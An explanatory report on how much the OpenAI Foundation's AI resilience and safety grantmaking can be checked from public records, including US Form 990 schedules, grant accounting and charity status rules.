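# Public disclosure of grantmaking by nonprofits that own frontier AI companies

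## The OpenAI Foundation and its promises to fund AI safety

The OpenAI Foundation is a US charity that controls OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and owns about a quarter of its shares. In October 2025 it promised $25 billion for medical research and for "AI resilience", its name for work on the risks of more capable AI. To find out how much of that money reaches AI safety, outsiders must rely on what the foundation chooses to publish and what US law requires charities to disclose about their grants.

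### How a charity came to control OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its mission was, and still is, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for larger research and products. The old terms capped each investor's profit at 100 times their original holding, and anything above that would have gone to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

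That arrangement ended on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which has ordinary shareholders but must also pursue a stated mission and consider the interests of people other than its shareholders. The restructuring removed the profit caps and gave the foundation ordinary shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the foundation's holding at 26%, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

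The foundation also received a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later at a set price. It gets these shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number increases the further the price is above that mark. Critics thought this was poor compensation for losing the caps. Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, called the change an enormous loss for the nonprofit if OpenAI succeeds on the scale its founders talked about, since the caps would have mattered only then.

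The foundation holds only 26% of the company but controls it through special voting rights that no other shareholder has. It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The Delaware Department of Justice confirmed those powers in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), when it conditionally agreed not to oppose the restructuring. It added that a safety committee of the foundation's board can stop the release of a model.

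The foundation and the company have largely the same directors. Under the October 2025 plan, every foundation director also sat on the company's board except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, and a second director was to leave the company's board within a year. Obsolete reported that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, thought the overlap significantly undermined the power to hire and fire. The overlap also matters for grants, because most of the people responsible for the foundation's giving are also responsible for a company whose models some grantees may want to test. That is a good reason to want a record of the grants that doesn't rely only on the foundation's own account.

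Nearly all of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with a stake it valued at about $167 billion, according to a New York Times report excerpted by Slashdot in *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). To make grants on the promised scale, the foundation has to sell shares or find the money elsewhere, so the stake's value is a poor guide to how much it gives in any one year.

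### Whether any other charity is in the same position

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the nearest comparison. It is also a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, explains that a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds a special class of stock that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The stock has no economic rights, so the Trust does not gain when Anthropic's value rises, and the holding provides no money for grants.

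The Trust's governing power also has limits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

There is no sign that the Trust makes grants, but a grant could in principle go unseen. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), the Trust's founding agreement is not public and the Trust has no duty to make public filings. The Trust's lack of an economic stake is better evidence that it makes no grants. The Trust does comment publicly at the end of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its progress toward its charter.

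As of December 2026, the OpenAI Foundation is the only clear case of a charity that both controls and has a large financial stake in a frontier AI company, meaning one that builds the most capable general-purpose models. Google and Meta build their models inside companies with ordinary shareholders and no charity in charge. A public benefit corporation isn't a charity either, because its owners can profit from it.

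### The two promises

Bret Taylor, who chairs the foundation's board, announced the first promise on the day the restructuring closed. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) wrote that the foundation would start by committing $25 billion to two areas. One was health, including the search for cures, and the other was "technical solutions to AI resilience". He compared the second area to cybersecurity, writing that the internet needed an industry to protect banks, hospitals and power grids, and that AI now needs something similar.

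The $25 billion was a little under a fifth of what the foundation's shares were then worth. Taylor did not say how much would go to each of the two areas, and gave no timetable. Fortune (2026) also noted the lack of a timetable. This matters because the foundation could keep its promise by giving $5 billion a year for five years, which would make it one of the largest givers anywhere, or $500 million a year for fifty. Without a deadline, there is no date on which anyone could say that it had broken the promise.

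The second promise is smaller and easier to check. On 24 March 2026, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the next year in life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and community programmes. Part of this money counts toward the $25 billion promised in October, so the two promises do not add up to $26 billion. Taylor did not say how much they overlap, but spending on jobs and community programmes presumably does not count, because the October promise covered two other areas.

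The March promise uses the word "invest", which is broader than "grant". The foundation told Bloomberg Law, for *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026), that the money would go out through external grants and programmes, so it could reach $1 billion while giving rather less than that to other organisations. The period is also slightly uncertain, because Bloomberg Law described the sum as spending for 2026, whereas a year from Taylor's announcement runs to March 2027.

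The OpenAI Foundation's programmes have also changed. It had two areas in October 2025 and four programmes in March 2026. By the autumn of 2026, its home page listed three priority programmes: life sciences, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. Jobs was not among them, although the foundation had by then launched a separate programme for it. These changes are understandable in an organisation that was hiring its first senior staff, but they make totals by programme hard to compare between announcements.

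### What AI resilience covers

Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the resilience programme. In an essay published after the March update, Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, set out four areas for its first work:

- Biological threats. The foundation wants to make it harder for malicious people to get the knowledge and materials for a pathogen, to spot new outbreaks sooner, and to improve defences such as protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and medical countermeasures.
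- Cybersecurity, with most attention to organisations that matter to society but cannot afford the defences that large companies buy.
- AI model safety, which concerns the AI systems themselves: whether they are truthful and reliable, whether they do what people intend, and whether people keep control of them.
- The effects of AI on young people, beginning with independent research on how it affects their learning, development and relationships.

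Cybersecurity was missing from the list in March, which had only the other three.

Only the third area is AI safety in the narrow sense. It would pay for work such as independent testing of models, ways to verify that a model is safe once it is in use, and research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. A study of teenagers' friendships or a security upgrade for a rural hospital would also count as an AI resilience grant. So would air filters for schools, though funding them would reveal nothing about whether any model behaves as it should. The link to AI can be even looser in biosecurity, because Taylor's March description included naturally occurring outbreaks as well as those that AI makes possible.

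Zaremba defends the breadth by arguing that alignment is only one part of a larger problem. He wrote that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment. He still calls it critical, but compares the larger problem to making electricity safe, which took testing bodies and wiring codes as well as better wires. The argument has some merit, because if someone uses a model to design a pathogen, good air filtration saves lives whether or not the model was aligned. A person who cares about harm from AI in general might well prefer the filters to another alignment paper. But a single total doesn't give outsiders enough information to judge whether the foundation has chosen a sensible mix.

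Neither promise sets a minimum for model safety. Zaremba wrote that the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but he did not say how much each of the four areas would receive. It would be very surprising if model safety received nothing, given how central he says alignment is, but the published total is consistent with a share of either $20 million or $100 million.

Some grants will fall into more than one area. Testing whether a chatbot will help a user make a dangerous virus is both biosecurity and model safety, and testing whether it behaves well with a distressed fourteen-year-old is both model safety and youth work. To sort such grants, a reader needs a description of what the money is for, not just the name of the programme.

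### Commitment, approval and payment

A charity gives away money in three stages, which news reports often confuse. It first commits a sum to a purpose, then approves a particular amount for a named recipient, and finally pays the recipient.

Suppose a charity announces in March that it will spend $10 million on testing AI models. In June its board agrees to give $3 million of that to a university laboratory over three years, and in September it sends the laboratory the first $1 million. In October, people could cite documents to say that the charity has given $10 million, $3 million or $1 million for testing. Each smaller amount is part of the larger one, so adding them up would count some of the same dollars two or three times. The remaining $9 million is also not certain to be paid. The laboratory might lose its lead researcher and hand back the grant, or the charity might change its mind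 about the $7 million it hasn't yet committed to anyone.

On 4 December 2026, the Chinese financial site Eastmoney reported the foundation's own figures in *OpenAI基金会据悉持有价值1670亿美元股份 跻身全美最大慈善机构之列*. The foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. It had kept its March promise months early if the promise was about approvals, but was still short if it was about payments. Taylor's "expects to invest" fits either reading. The phrase "approved grant commitments" also leaves unclear whether every dollar already has a named recipient. The figures cover the whole foundation, with no separate amount for resilience or model safety.

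For a record of a grant to be useful in checking the promises, it has to give five facts:

- The recipient. Without a name nobody can ask the grantee whether the money came, or notice that two announcements describe the same grant.
- The amount, for that grant alone. A total shared among twenty organisations cannot be split by purpose afterwards.
- The purpose, in enough detail to tell work on model safety from the rest of AI resilience.
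- The date, so that a reader can place the grant inside or outside the year that the March promise covers.
- The stage: whether the figure is a commitment, an approval or a payment.

Of the details on this list, the $25 billion promise has an amount, a broad purpose and a stage. The $1 billion promise adds a rough date, but its purpose covers more programmes and its stage is debatable. The $130 million in resilience grants was the most concrete of the three because it concerned actual grants close to approval, but Zaremba's essay didn't name the recipients or say how much each would get. To find that information, an outsider has to look at records of individual grants. The one such record that US law requires most charities of any size to produce is the annual tax return.

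## What the federal tax return says about grants

Most US charities above a modest size must file an annual return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Charities usually owe little or no income tax, so most of the form covers where the money came from, who runs the organisation, what it spent and whom it supported. According to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025), some members of the public use the form as their main or only source of information about an organisation.

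A charity must file the full Form 990 if it takes in at least $200,000 in a year or ends the year with at least $500,000 in assets. Charities that tax law classifies as private foundations file a different return, Form 990-PF. The OpenAI Foundation, despite its name, has filed Form 990.

Every Form 990 filer completes a core form of twelve parts. A checklist in Part IV determines which schedules it must attach, including Schedule I for grants within the United States and Schedule F for grants abroad. Before the 2008 tax year, charities reported grants in attachments with no set structure, according to the IRS's *Form 990 Redesign for Tax Year 2008* (2007). Schedule I replaced those with a standard table, so readers can compare grants across charities.

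### A $2 million grant to a US laboratory

Suppose that in 2026 a charity approves a $2 million grant to a nonprofit laboratory in California and pays it in full that year. The laboratory will study whether AI models hide their abilities when tested. The grant appears in three places on the charity's return.

Part IX, the statement of expenses, has one line for grants to US organisations and governments, one for grants to individuals in the US, and one for all foreign grants. The $2 million is included in the total on the first line, where a reader can't tell it from a grant to a hospital. The total is still useful because it excludes the charity's costs of choosing and monitoring grantees, such as programme staff salaries. The OpenAI Foundation plans to reach its $1 billion through both external grants and its own programmes, and Part IX should let a reader separate the two.

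In Part III, the charity describes its three largest programmes by spending and gives the total expenses of each and the portion that went out as grants. The IRS asks for concrete results where there are any, such as the number of publications issued, and a statement of the objective where the output is intangible, as in research. Smaller programmes need much less detail. The IRS currently tells charities to leave the programme code blank, so each charity describes its work in its own terms. If the foundation reported AI resilience as a single programme, Part III would give its total resilience grants for the year but would not separate grants for air filters from grants for alignment research.

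Only Schedule I has a row for the laboratory itself. With the column headings on the IRS's form, the row would look like this:

| Column | Entry for the imaginary grant |
|---|---|
| (a) Name and address | The laboratory's full legal name and mailing address |
| (b) EIN | Its employer identification number, which is a tax number for organisations |
| (c) Tax code section | 501(c)(3), the section for charities |
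| (d) Amount of cash grant | $2,000,000 |
| (e) to (g) Noncash assistance, with its valuation and description | None |
| (h) Purpose | "Research on AI model evaluation" |

A reader can use the tax number to look up the laboratory's own return and check whether its income is consistent with the grant. Column (c) is left blank if the recipient is neither tax-exempt nor part of a government, so a grant to a start-up would also be listed.

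The noncash columns could matter for a charity whose wealth is nearly all shares. If the charity gave a grantee stock in the company it controls, it would enter the stock's fair market value, or an appraised or estimated value if the stock had no ready market price.

A charity has to list a recipient only if it gave that recipient more than $5,000 over the year. This threshold leaves out very little of a large funder's grantmaking. A thousand unlisted grants of $5,000 would total $5 million, or 0.5% of the $1 billion the foundation says it has approved.

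The schedule also loses detail by giving each recipient one row, with its total for the year. If a university receives $2 million for testing AI models and $8 million for vaccine research, the row shows only $10 million. The charity can explain the split in the schedule's space for supplementary notes, and a careful one would. Someone adding up safety spending needs that split for a university that works on both AI and biology.

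The purpose entry can be very short. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2024) set no minimum length, and although they rule out general terms such as "scientific" and "educational", they give "general support" and "laboratory construction" as examples of more specific descriptions. "General support" is good enough for a grant to a laboratory that does only AI safety research, since the name in column (a) already shows what the money is for. The same entry is nearly useless for a grant to a large policy institute with one small AI team. A phrase like "AI research" would be little better, because it could describe work to make models either safer or more capable.

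The row also names only the immediate recipient. If the charity gives the $2 million to an intermediary that picks several small laboratories to fund, the intermediary's name goes in column (a). To find the laboratories, a reader would have to look for the intermediary's own return, which might cover a later year.

On Schedule I, the charity describes in general terms how it monitors whether grantees use their grants properly. This description covers the whole grant programme, so it might mention annual reports or site visits without showing whether the California laboratory delivered anything.

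The IRS's draft *Instructions for Schedule I (Form 990)* (2026), released in July for the 2026 tax year, keep the same columns and $5,000 threshold. The change in the draft concerns contributions to Trump accounts, a new kind of savings account for children.

### The same grant to a British university

Suppose instead that the $2 million goes to a British university for the same research. The charity then reports it on the foreign grants line of Part IX and lists it in Schedule F rather than Schedule I. Like Schedule I, Schedule F has columns for the recipient's name and tax number, but the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule F (Form 990)* (2023) require charities to leave both empty.

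The public entry shows only the region, purpose, amount and method of payment. The regions are large. Britain is in "Europe (Including Iceland and Greenland)", which stretches from Portugal to Turkey. The entry would therefore be something like "Europe", "research on AI model evaluation", "$2,000,000" and "wire transfer". The purpose could even be listed as "general support", because the rule for describing it is the same as for US grants.

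The government has no fuller version of the schedule on file because the IRS doesn't ask for foreign grantees' names on it. The IRS publishes an annotated copy of its *Schedule F (Form 990)* (2024) that marks the data field behind each box, and the name and tax-number columns have no field. Charities must file electronically, so they have no field in which to enter this information. The IRS's *2008 Schedule F (Form 990) Instructions* (2008), a draft for the first year of the redesigned form, had already dropped the requirement to name foreign grantees. A draft revision, the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule F (Form 990)* (2024), kept the rule against completing the two columns.

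A charity can choose to name its foreign grantees in the schedule's supplementary notes, which are open to any additional information. If the university publicised the grant, a reader could also look for a European row in Schedule F with the same amount and a similar purpose, and a match would be fairly good evidence that the grant was real. This works only for a reader who already knows about the grant, because the row doesn't name the university.

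Sending a grant through an American organisation doesn't necessarily mean the foreign recipient will be named. Some foreign universities have US fundraising charities, and a grant to one of these to support the university still belongs on Schedule F. Grants to foreign governments are reported the same way, so a grant to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, would appear as money to an unnamed European recipient. This is a serious gap for AI safety, since much of the research happens outside the United States.

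### A fellowship for one researcher

Charities also support individual researchers directly. If a charity pays a doctoral student in Boston $80,000 to spend a year on alignment research, the payment goes into the Part IX total for individuals in the US. The charity must also report the payment in a separate part of Schedule I if that total exceeds $5,000.

This part of the schedule has a row for each type of assistance and no place for the names of the people who received it. If the charity paid 25 such fellowships, the row might read "fellowships for AI safety research", 25 recipients, $2,000,000. The IRS lets a charity that can't determine the number of recipients estimate it, as long as the charity explains how. A reader can calculate the average fellowship but can't check whether any particular person received one, or whether a fellow was related to someone at the charity. Privacy is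 an obvious reason to omit names, and it seems a much stronger reason for a student than for a university.

A nonprofit reports fellowships for people living abroad on Schedule F, with one row for each type of assistance in each region. Recipients are classified by where they live, so a French citizen studying in Boston counts as a US recipient.

The same fellowship money can be more or less visible depending on how the charity arranges it:

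- If it gives $2 million to a university and lets the university choose the fellows, it reports a grant to an organisation, and the university's name appears.
- If it pays the university but earmarks the money for particular students, it reports assistance to individuals, with no student named and no column for the university.
- If it hires the researchers itself, their pay counts as salaries, and they disappear from the grant schedules altogether.

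### A grant that runs for three years

Research grants often run for more than one year, and the amount a charity reports for each year then depends on its accounting method. A charity that uses cash accounting records an expense when it pays. Under accrual accounting, it records the expense when it takes on the obligation, even if it will pay most of the money later. The charity reports its method in Part XII of the return.

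Suppose the California laboratory's grant is $6 million, in payments of $2 million on 31 December of 2026, 2027 and 2028. ASC 958, the US accounting standard for nonprofits, treats a firm promise like this as an expense of 2026. The charity counts the later payments at their present value, which is a little less than their face value because money that it pays in the future can earn interest in the meantime. With an interest rate of 4%, the present value in millions of dollars is

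2 + 2/1.04 + 2/1.04² ≈ 5.77

The missing $0.23 million becomes an expense over the next two years, as the payments draw nearer. The IRS allows charities to use these figures on Form 990 but doesn't insist on it. On a return that follows ASC 958, the grant would look like this:

| Year | Money sent | Grant reported in Part IX and Schedule I | Still unpaid at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.00 million | $5.77 million | $3.77 million |
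| 2027 | $2.00 million | $0.15 million | $1.92 million |
| 2028 | $2.00 million | $0.08 million | $0 |

The Schedule I column is headed "Amount of cash grant", so a reader of the 2026 return could easily think that the laboratory had already received $5.77 million. Someone who read only the 2027 return would see about $150,000 and might conclude that the charity had lost interest. Under cash accounting, Schedule I would list $2 million in each of the three years, and the 2026 row would not show that another $4 million was coming.

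The last column of the table comes from the balance sheet in Part X, which has a line for grants payable. The IRS defines this as the unpaid part of grants that the charity has committed to pay, whether or not it has told the grantees. It is a single total without names. It does let a reader work out how much money actually left the charity during the year:

payments = grants reported as expenses + unpaid grants at the start of the year − unpaid grants at the end

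For 2027 that gives 0.15 + 3.77 − 1.92 = 2.00, as it should. The result is too high if the charity cancels a grant, because the unpaid total then falls without any payment. Charities report such reversals separately in Part XI and itemise them in the notes, so a reader can subtract them. The method also works only for all grants together, so it can't show how much of the laboratory's $5.77 million had arrived by the end of 2026.

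An accrual return includes an unpaid promise only when it is definite enough to count as an obligation. If the laboratory gets its second $2 million only after an outside panel approves its first results, the grantmaker generally does not record that payment under ASC 958 until the panel approves them. A promise to spend money on a broad purpose, with no grantee yet, creates no grant payable, so the foundation's $25 billion pledge would not appear on these lines until it became particular grants.

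The foundation's figures for 2026, $1 billion approved and several hundred million paid, could lead to quite different returns. If the approved grants were unconditional and the foundation followed ASC 958, most of the $1 billion could appear as grants for 2026, with the unpaid part on the balance sheet. If many of the grants had conditions, the reported total would be closer to the amount paid. Either result could be correct accounting, so a gap between the announcement and the return wouldn't by itself be evidence that the foundation had exaggerated.

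### What the return adds when a charity controls a company

Form 990 also has sections on investments, insiders and related organisations. They help explain where grant money came from and who might benefit from it, but they contain little about what a grant is for.

A charity reports its stake in a private company on the balance-sheet line for securities without a public market. If the securities on that line make up at least 5% of its assets, it must itemise them on Schedule D, which covers supplementary financial information. Shares in a listed company usually go on a different line, but a holding as large as the OpenAI Foundation's would stay on the same line even if OpenAI went public. A charity that held its stake mainly to advance its mission could instead report it as a programme-related investment, which has its own line and its own part of Schedule D.

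A charity reports a rise in the value of its shares as revenue only when it sells them. Part VIII gives the total price, cost and gain for all the securities it sold. These totals are useful when a foundation has to sell shares before it can make large grants. If its reported grants grew by hundreds of millions of dollars while it sold nothing, a reader would want to know who had supplied the money.

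Schedule L covers loans, grants and business deals that involve insiders, such as directors, senior staff, founders, large donors, their relatives and companies they control. A nonprofit might have to report a grant that benefited a director's family on both Schedule L and Schedule I.

Schedule R lists the organisations that the charity controls or shares control with, including taxable companies, and some of the transactions between them. The charity must report interest, rent, royalties or annuities of any amount that it receives from a company it controls, and other kinds of transaction once they exceed $50,000 in a year. So if the foundation bought $1 million of computing from OpenAI for its grantees to use, that should be on Schedule R. The rule applies only if the company meets the tax code's test of control, which is ownership of more than half the stock by votes or by value. The foundation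 has only about a quarter by value, but it alone can appoint the company's directors, which is a strong reason to think it passes by votes.

A charity can't combine its return with that of a separate corporation, so the foundation's Schedule I doesn't include any grants that OpenAI makes from its corporate budget.

Part VI, on governance, is relevant to the overlap between the two boards. Charities must disclose business relationships among their directors, which the IRS defines to include being directors of the same business. This would cover most of the foundation's directors. The charity must also state whether it has a conflict-of-interest policy and describe any regular monitoring and enforcement of it. But for this question, the IRS doesn't count competing duties to two organisations as a conflict unless the person stands to gain financially. A director who sits on both boards and owns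 no OpenAI shares could therefore vote on a grant to one of the company's critics without having a conflict of interest under the form's definition.

### Who can read it, and the penalties

Anyone can ask to see a charity's return without giving a reason. The charity must let people inspect it free of charge at its main offices during business hours, take notes, and photocopy it if they bring their own equipment. The right covers the schedules and attachments and lasts for three years from the return's due date or filing date, whichever is later.

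A charity must also normally provide copies of its return, the same day to someone who asks in person and within 30 days to someone who writes. It may charge a reasonable fee for copying and postage. It can refuse individual requests for copies if it has made the return widely available on the internet, but it must still allow inspection. Anyone who can't get the return from the charity can ask the IRS, which supplies copies and lets people inspect returns at its offices for free.

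The identities of the charity's donors are the main information the public can't see. The charity lists large contributors on Schedule B, but it may remove their names and addresses from the public copy. The amounts stay public unless they would identify the donor. This makes the cross-check with a grantee's return a little stronger, because the California laboratory's public Schedule B might list a $2 million contribution from an anonymous source. No similar rule lets a charity remove the names of US organisations from its public Schedule I. If a grantee's name is missing from a return, it's usually because the IRS doesn't require it.

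The penalties for a bad return are small for a charity with a $167 billion stake. An organisation with more than $1,309,500 in annual receipts can owe $130 a day, up to $65,000, if its return is late, incomplete or incorrect. If the charity misses an IRS deadline to correct the return, the people responsible can owe $10 a day, up to $6,500 between them. Refusing to let the public inspect the return costs $25 a day, up to $13,000, with another $5,000 if the refusal is wilful.

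A charity that files nothing for three years in a row automatically loses its tax exemption, and people who wilfully fail to file or who file a fraudulent return can be fined and imprisoned. These rules give a large foundation strong reasons to file and to avoid outright falsehoods, but hardly any reason to write more than "general support" in the purpose column, because that entry is complete and correct.

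### The form and the five facts

Form 990 supplies the five facts that a useful grant record needs, but unevenly:

| Fact | US organisation | Foreign organisation | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Name, address and tax number, if the year's total exceeds $5,000 | Region only | Number of people, with the region if they live abroad |
| Amount | One total per recipient for the year | One total per recipient for the year | One total for each type of assistance, split by region abroad |
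| Purpose | A short description; "general support" is enough | A short description; "general support" is enough | The type of assistance or the use of the money |
| Date | Tax year only | Tax year only | Tax year only |
| Stage | Payments under cash accounting; may include unpaid sums under accrual | Payments under cash accounting; may include unpaid sums under accrual | Payments under cash accounting; may include unpaid sums under accrual |

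## How charity status changes what must be disclosed

A private foundation has to name its foreign grantees and list the grants it has approved but not yet paid. The OpenAI Foundation doesn't have to do either, because it is a public charity. The word "foundation" in a charity's name doesn't affect its tax class. US law treats every charity as a private foundation unless it fits an exception, such as those for churches, schools, hospitals and charities with broad public support. Charities that fit an exception are public charities and file Form 990.

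The name "OpenAI Foundation" still causes mistakes. Grantable's *OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc*, a profile on a grant-search site, labels the 2024 return a Form 990-PF and has blank rows for payout figures that only private foundations report. The return is a Form 990, which has the words "except private foundations" printed under its title. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page in its database of nonprofit tax returns, lists Form 990 for every year from 2016 to 2024.

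### The public support test

A charity claims its exception on Schedule A of Form 990. If it relies on public support, it adds up its income over five tax years and calculates:

public support percentage = (contributions − amounts above the donor cap) ÷ total support × 100

A charity can count each donor's gifts over the five years as public support only up to 2% of its total support. This cap doesn't apply to gifts from governments and other publicly supported charities. Total support includes all contributions, even the part above the cap, plus interest, dividends, rents and some other income.

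A charity passes if the result is at least one-third, and it then also qualifies for the following year. If the result is between 10% and one-third, the charity can still qualify under the "facts and circumstances" test by showing that it actively seeks public support and has other features of a public institution, such as a board that represents the community.

Suppose a charity has received $8 million in gifts and $2 million in interest over five years, so that its total support is $10 million and the cap is $200,000. One wealthy donor gave $6 million of the gifts, and 100 others gave $20,000 each. Only $200,000 of the large gift counts, so in millions of dollars the result is

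(0.2 + 2.0) ÷ 10 = 22%

This charity fails the one-third test but could try the second route. If the $6 million had come from another public charity, all of it would count and the result would be 80%.

### OpenAI's results

OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2022 and OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 both include the calculation:

| | 2022 return (2018 to 2022) | 2024 return (2020 to 2024) |
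|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $86,163,935 | $7,693,730 |
| Amount above the donor cap | $39,825,320 | $0 |
| Public support | $46,338,615 | $7,693,730 |
| Total support | $86,382,626 | $8,868,826 |
| Result | 53.64% | 86.75% |

The results for 2021 and 2023 were 68.00% and 98.78%. All four results are well above one-third, and the 2024 return does not include the explanation that the 10% route requires, so the charity has evidently relied on the one-third test.

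The 2024 result rests on very little money, though it looks comfortable. The charity received $4,433 in gifts that year and $686,838 in investment income. Nearly all its public support came from gifts of $2.7 million in 2020 and $5.0 million in 2023. The 2020 gifts drop out of the 2025 calculation, so unless new donors gave that year, the charity, which holds a $167 billion stake, has about $5 million of public support to count.

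The result also depends on the zero in the donor-cap row. In the 2024 calculation, the cap was 2% of total support, or about $177,000. If a single private donor had given all of the 2023 money, the result would have been 32.1%, just under one-third. The 2023 result of 98.78% also implies that nothing was subtracted, even though the 2022 return subtracted $39.8 million and its five-year period shared four years with the 2023 one.

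There are innocent explanations. The large private gifts may all have arrived in 2018, the year that dropped out of the calculation, and later gifts may have come through other public charities, whose gifts the cap doesn't affect. Outsiders can't check this from Schedule A because it doesn't name donors.

### How the shares count

A rise in the value of OpenAI's shares does not affect the test, even when the foundation sells them, because Schedule A excludes gains from the sale of capital assets. The foundation could therefore sell $10 billion of stock without changing its result.

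It's less obvious how to count the shares it received in the October 2025 restructuring. It is natural to treat them as an exchange for its old rights in the company, which would also keep them out of the calculation. If they counted as a $130 billion gift from the company, nearly all of the gift would be above the cap and the result would be about 2%. However, a charity can leave out an "unusual grant", and Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Issues PLR Determining Unusual Grant Exclusion for Public Support* (2026) reported a ruling that let one charity keep its status that way under a related support test. The New York Times report on the 2025 return, which Slashdot excerpted, gives the value of the stake but not the result of the test.

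Interest and dividends do count, and they could far exceed $5 million of gifts. If the foundation sold $1 billion of shares and kept the cash for a year at 4% interest, adding that $40 million to the 2024 figures would cut the result from 87% to 16%. A 0.1% dividend on its $140 billion of equity would cut it to 5%, too low even for the second route. So the foundation's tax class may depend on whether it spends the proceeds of share sales quickly or holds them in interest-bearing accounts.

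A charity that fails the public support test two years in a row generally has to start filing as a private foundation. The 2024 result also covers 2025, so the OpenAI Foundation could first lose its public charity status this way in 2026.

### What Form 990-PF would add

The two classes differ in what they must publish and in how they must behave:

| | Public charity (Form 990) | Private foundation (Form 990-PF) |
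|---|---|---|
| Grants paid | Names US organisations; gives only the region for foreign ones | Names recipients in the US and abroad |
| Grants approved but unpaid | At most one total, without names | A list of the year's approvals, with each recipient, purpose and amount |
| Minimum payout | None | Roughly 5% of investment assets a year |
| Business holdings | No general limit | Usually at most 20% of a company's voting stock, counting insiders' shares |
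| Tax on investment income | Usually none | 1.39%, including gains on shares |
| Grants to non-charities | A general account of how it monitors grants | Specific checks, with a public report on each grant |
| Large donors | Names withheld | Names public |

The list of approved grants would be especially useful for checking the foundation's promises. For the imaginary three-year, $6 million grant to the California laboratory, the 2026 Form 990-PF would list $2 million as paid and $4 million as approved for future payment, so readers could see that the whole grant had not yet been sent. The return would also include the name of the British university, which appears only as "Europe" on Schedule F.

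The checks on grants to non-charities, known as expenditure responsibility, would produce even more detail. Before a private foundation gives $2 million to a start-up that tests AI models, it must look into the company and sign an agreement with it on how the company will use the money. The start-up must then report on its spending. The foundation's return must include the grant's amount and purpose, what the start-up has spent so far, and whether it diverted any of the money. The same rules apply to many foreign organisations, unless the foundation establishes that the recipient is equivalent to a US public charity.

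Form 990-PF wouldn't fix the vague descriptions, because a private foundation can also write "general support" as a grant's purpose.

### What a 5% payout could mean

The foundation's stake at the end of 2025 consisted of about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. Applying the 5% rule to both gives:

0.05 × $167 billion = $8.35 billion a year

At that rate, about $8 billion a year, the foundation would use up its $25 billion pledge in three years. The $1 billion it approved during 2026 is about an eighth of that yearly amount, and approved money normally doesn't count until it is paid out.

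The actual requirement could differ greatly from $8.35 billion. The rule covers assets that a foundation holds as investments, with deductions for certain debts and a 1.5% allowance for working cash. The allowance alone would reduce the figure to $8.22 billion. If the rights to further shares didn't count, it would fall to about $7 billion.

The value of the stake is also uncertain, because OpenAI's shares had no public market price at the end of 2025. A balance sheet can be a very poor guide to market value. The 2024 return listed zero on every investment line, although the charity already controlled the company. The payout rule uses fair market value, and the stake has probably risen in value during 2026, which would increase the required payout.

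The largest uncertainty is whether the stake counts as an investment. Private foundations can exclude assets they use directly for their charitable purpose, including a business whose work is closely related to that purpose. OpenAI's 2024 return describes the for-profit companies as legally bound to pursue the charity's mission, and a lawyer could use that to argue that the shares should be excluded from the payout calculation. If the argument succeeded, the required payout would be close to zero. The argument would be hard to make for a company that is mostly owned by outside investors and sells subscriptions to hundreds of millions of people, but a lot of money depends on it.

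Not all of the $8.35 billion would have to be paid out as grants. Reasonable costs of running charitable programmes also count toward the minimum payout, as do some investments made for charitable reasons, and a foundation that pays out more than the minimum can apply the excess to later years. The details can take years to settle. EY (2026) described a ruling in which the IRS let a private foundation recalculate its payout figures for past years, including otherwise closed years, after it had leased property to a charity at a nominal rent.

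### The limit on owning a business

The business-holdings rule would probably cause the OpenAI Foundation more trouble than the payout requirement. The rule measures voting stock mainly by the power to elect directors, and the foundation appoints the company's whole board, so its holdings are far above the 20% limit.

A private foundation that is given too much of a company's stock normally has five years to sell the excess, and it can ask the IRS for more time. Rutgers' *Foundation Granted Additional Time to Sell Excess Business Holdings* (2025) describes a foundation that inherited shares in a company that owned a hotel. The IRS gave the foundation an extension after it had worked with several brokers and held advanced talks with possible buyers. Selling control of OpenAI would be considerably harder, and the buyer would gain the power to replace the company's directors.

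An exception passed in 2018 lets a private foundation own all of a business if the business gives all its profits to charity and most of the foundation's directors don't serve on the company's board. OpenAI wouldn't qualify because it has outside shareholders and the foundation's and company's boards largely overlap. The foundation's best argument would again be that the company's work itself serves a charitable purpose, which would help it avoid both the payout requirement and the limit on holdings.

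### Whether the foundation should keep its status

In *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, the tax scholar Ellen Aprill argues that the charity still qualifies as a public charity, although some commentators speculated after the restructuring that it had become a private foundation. The results on its recent returns are consistent with her view, and the support test does not depend on a charity's wealth or on whether it controls a company. Aprill also has concerns about some of the current rules for both public charities and private foundations.

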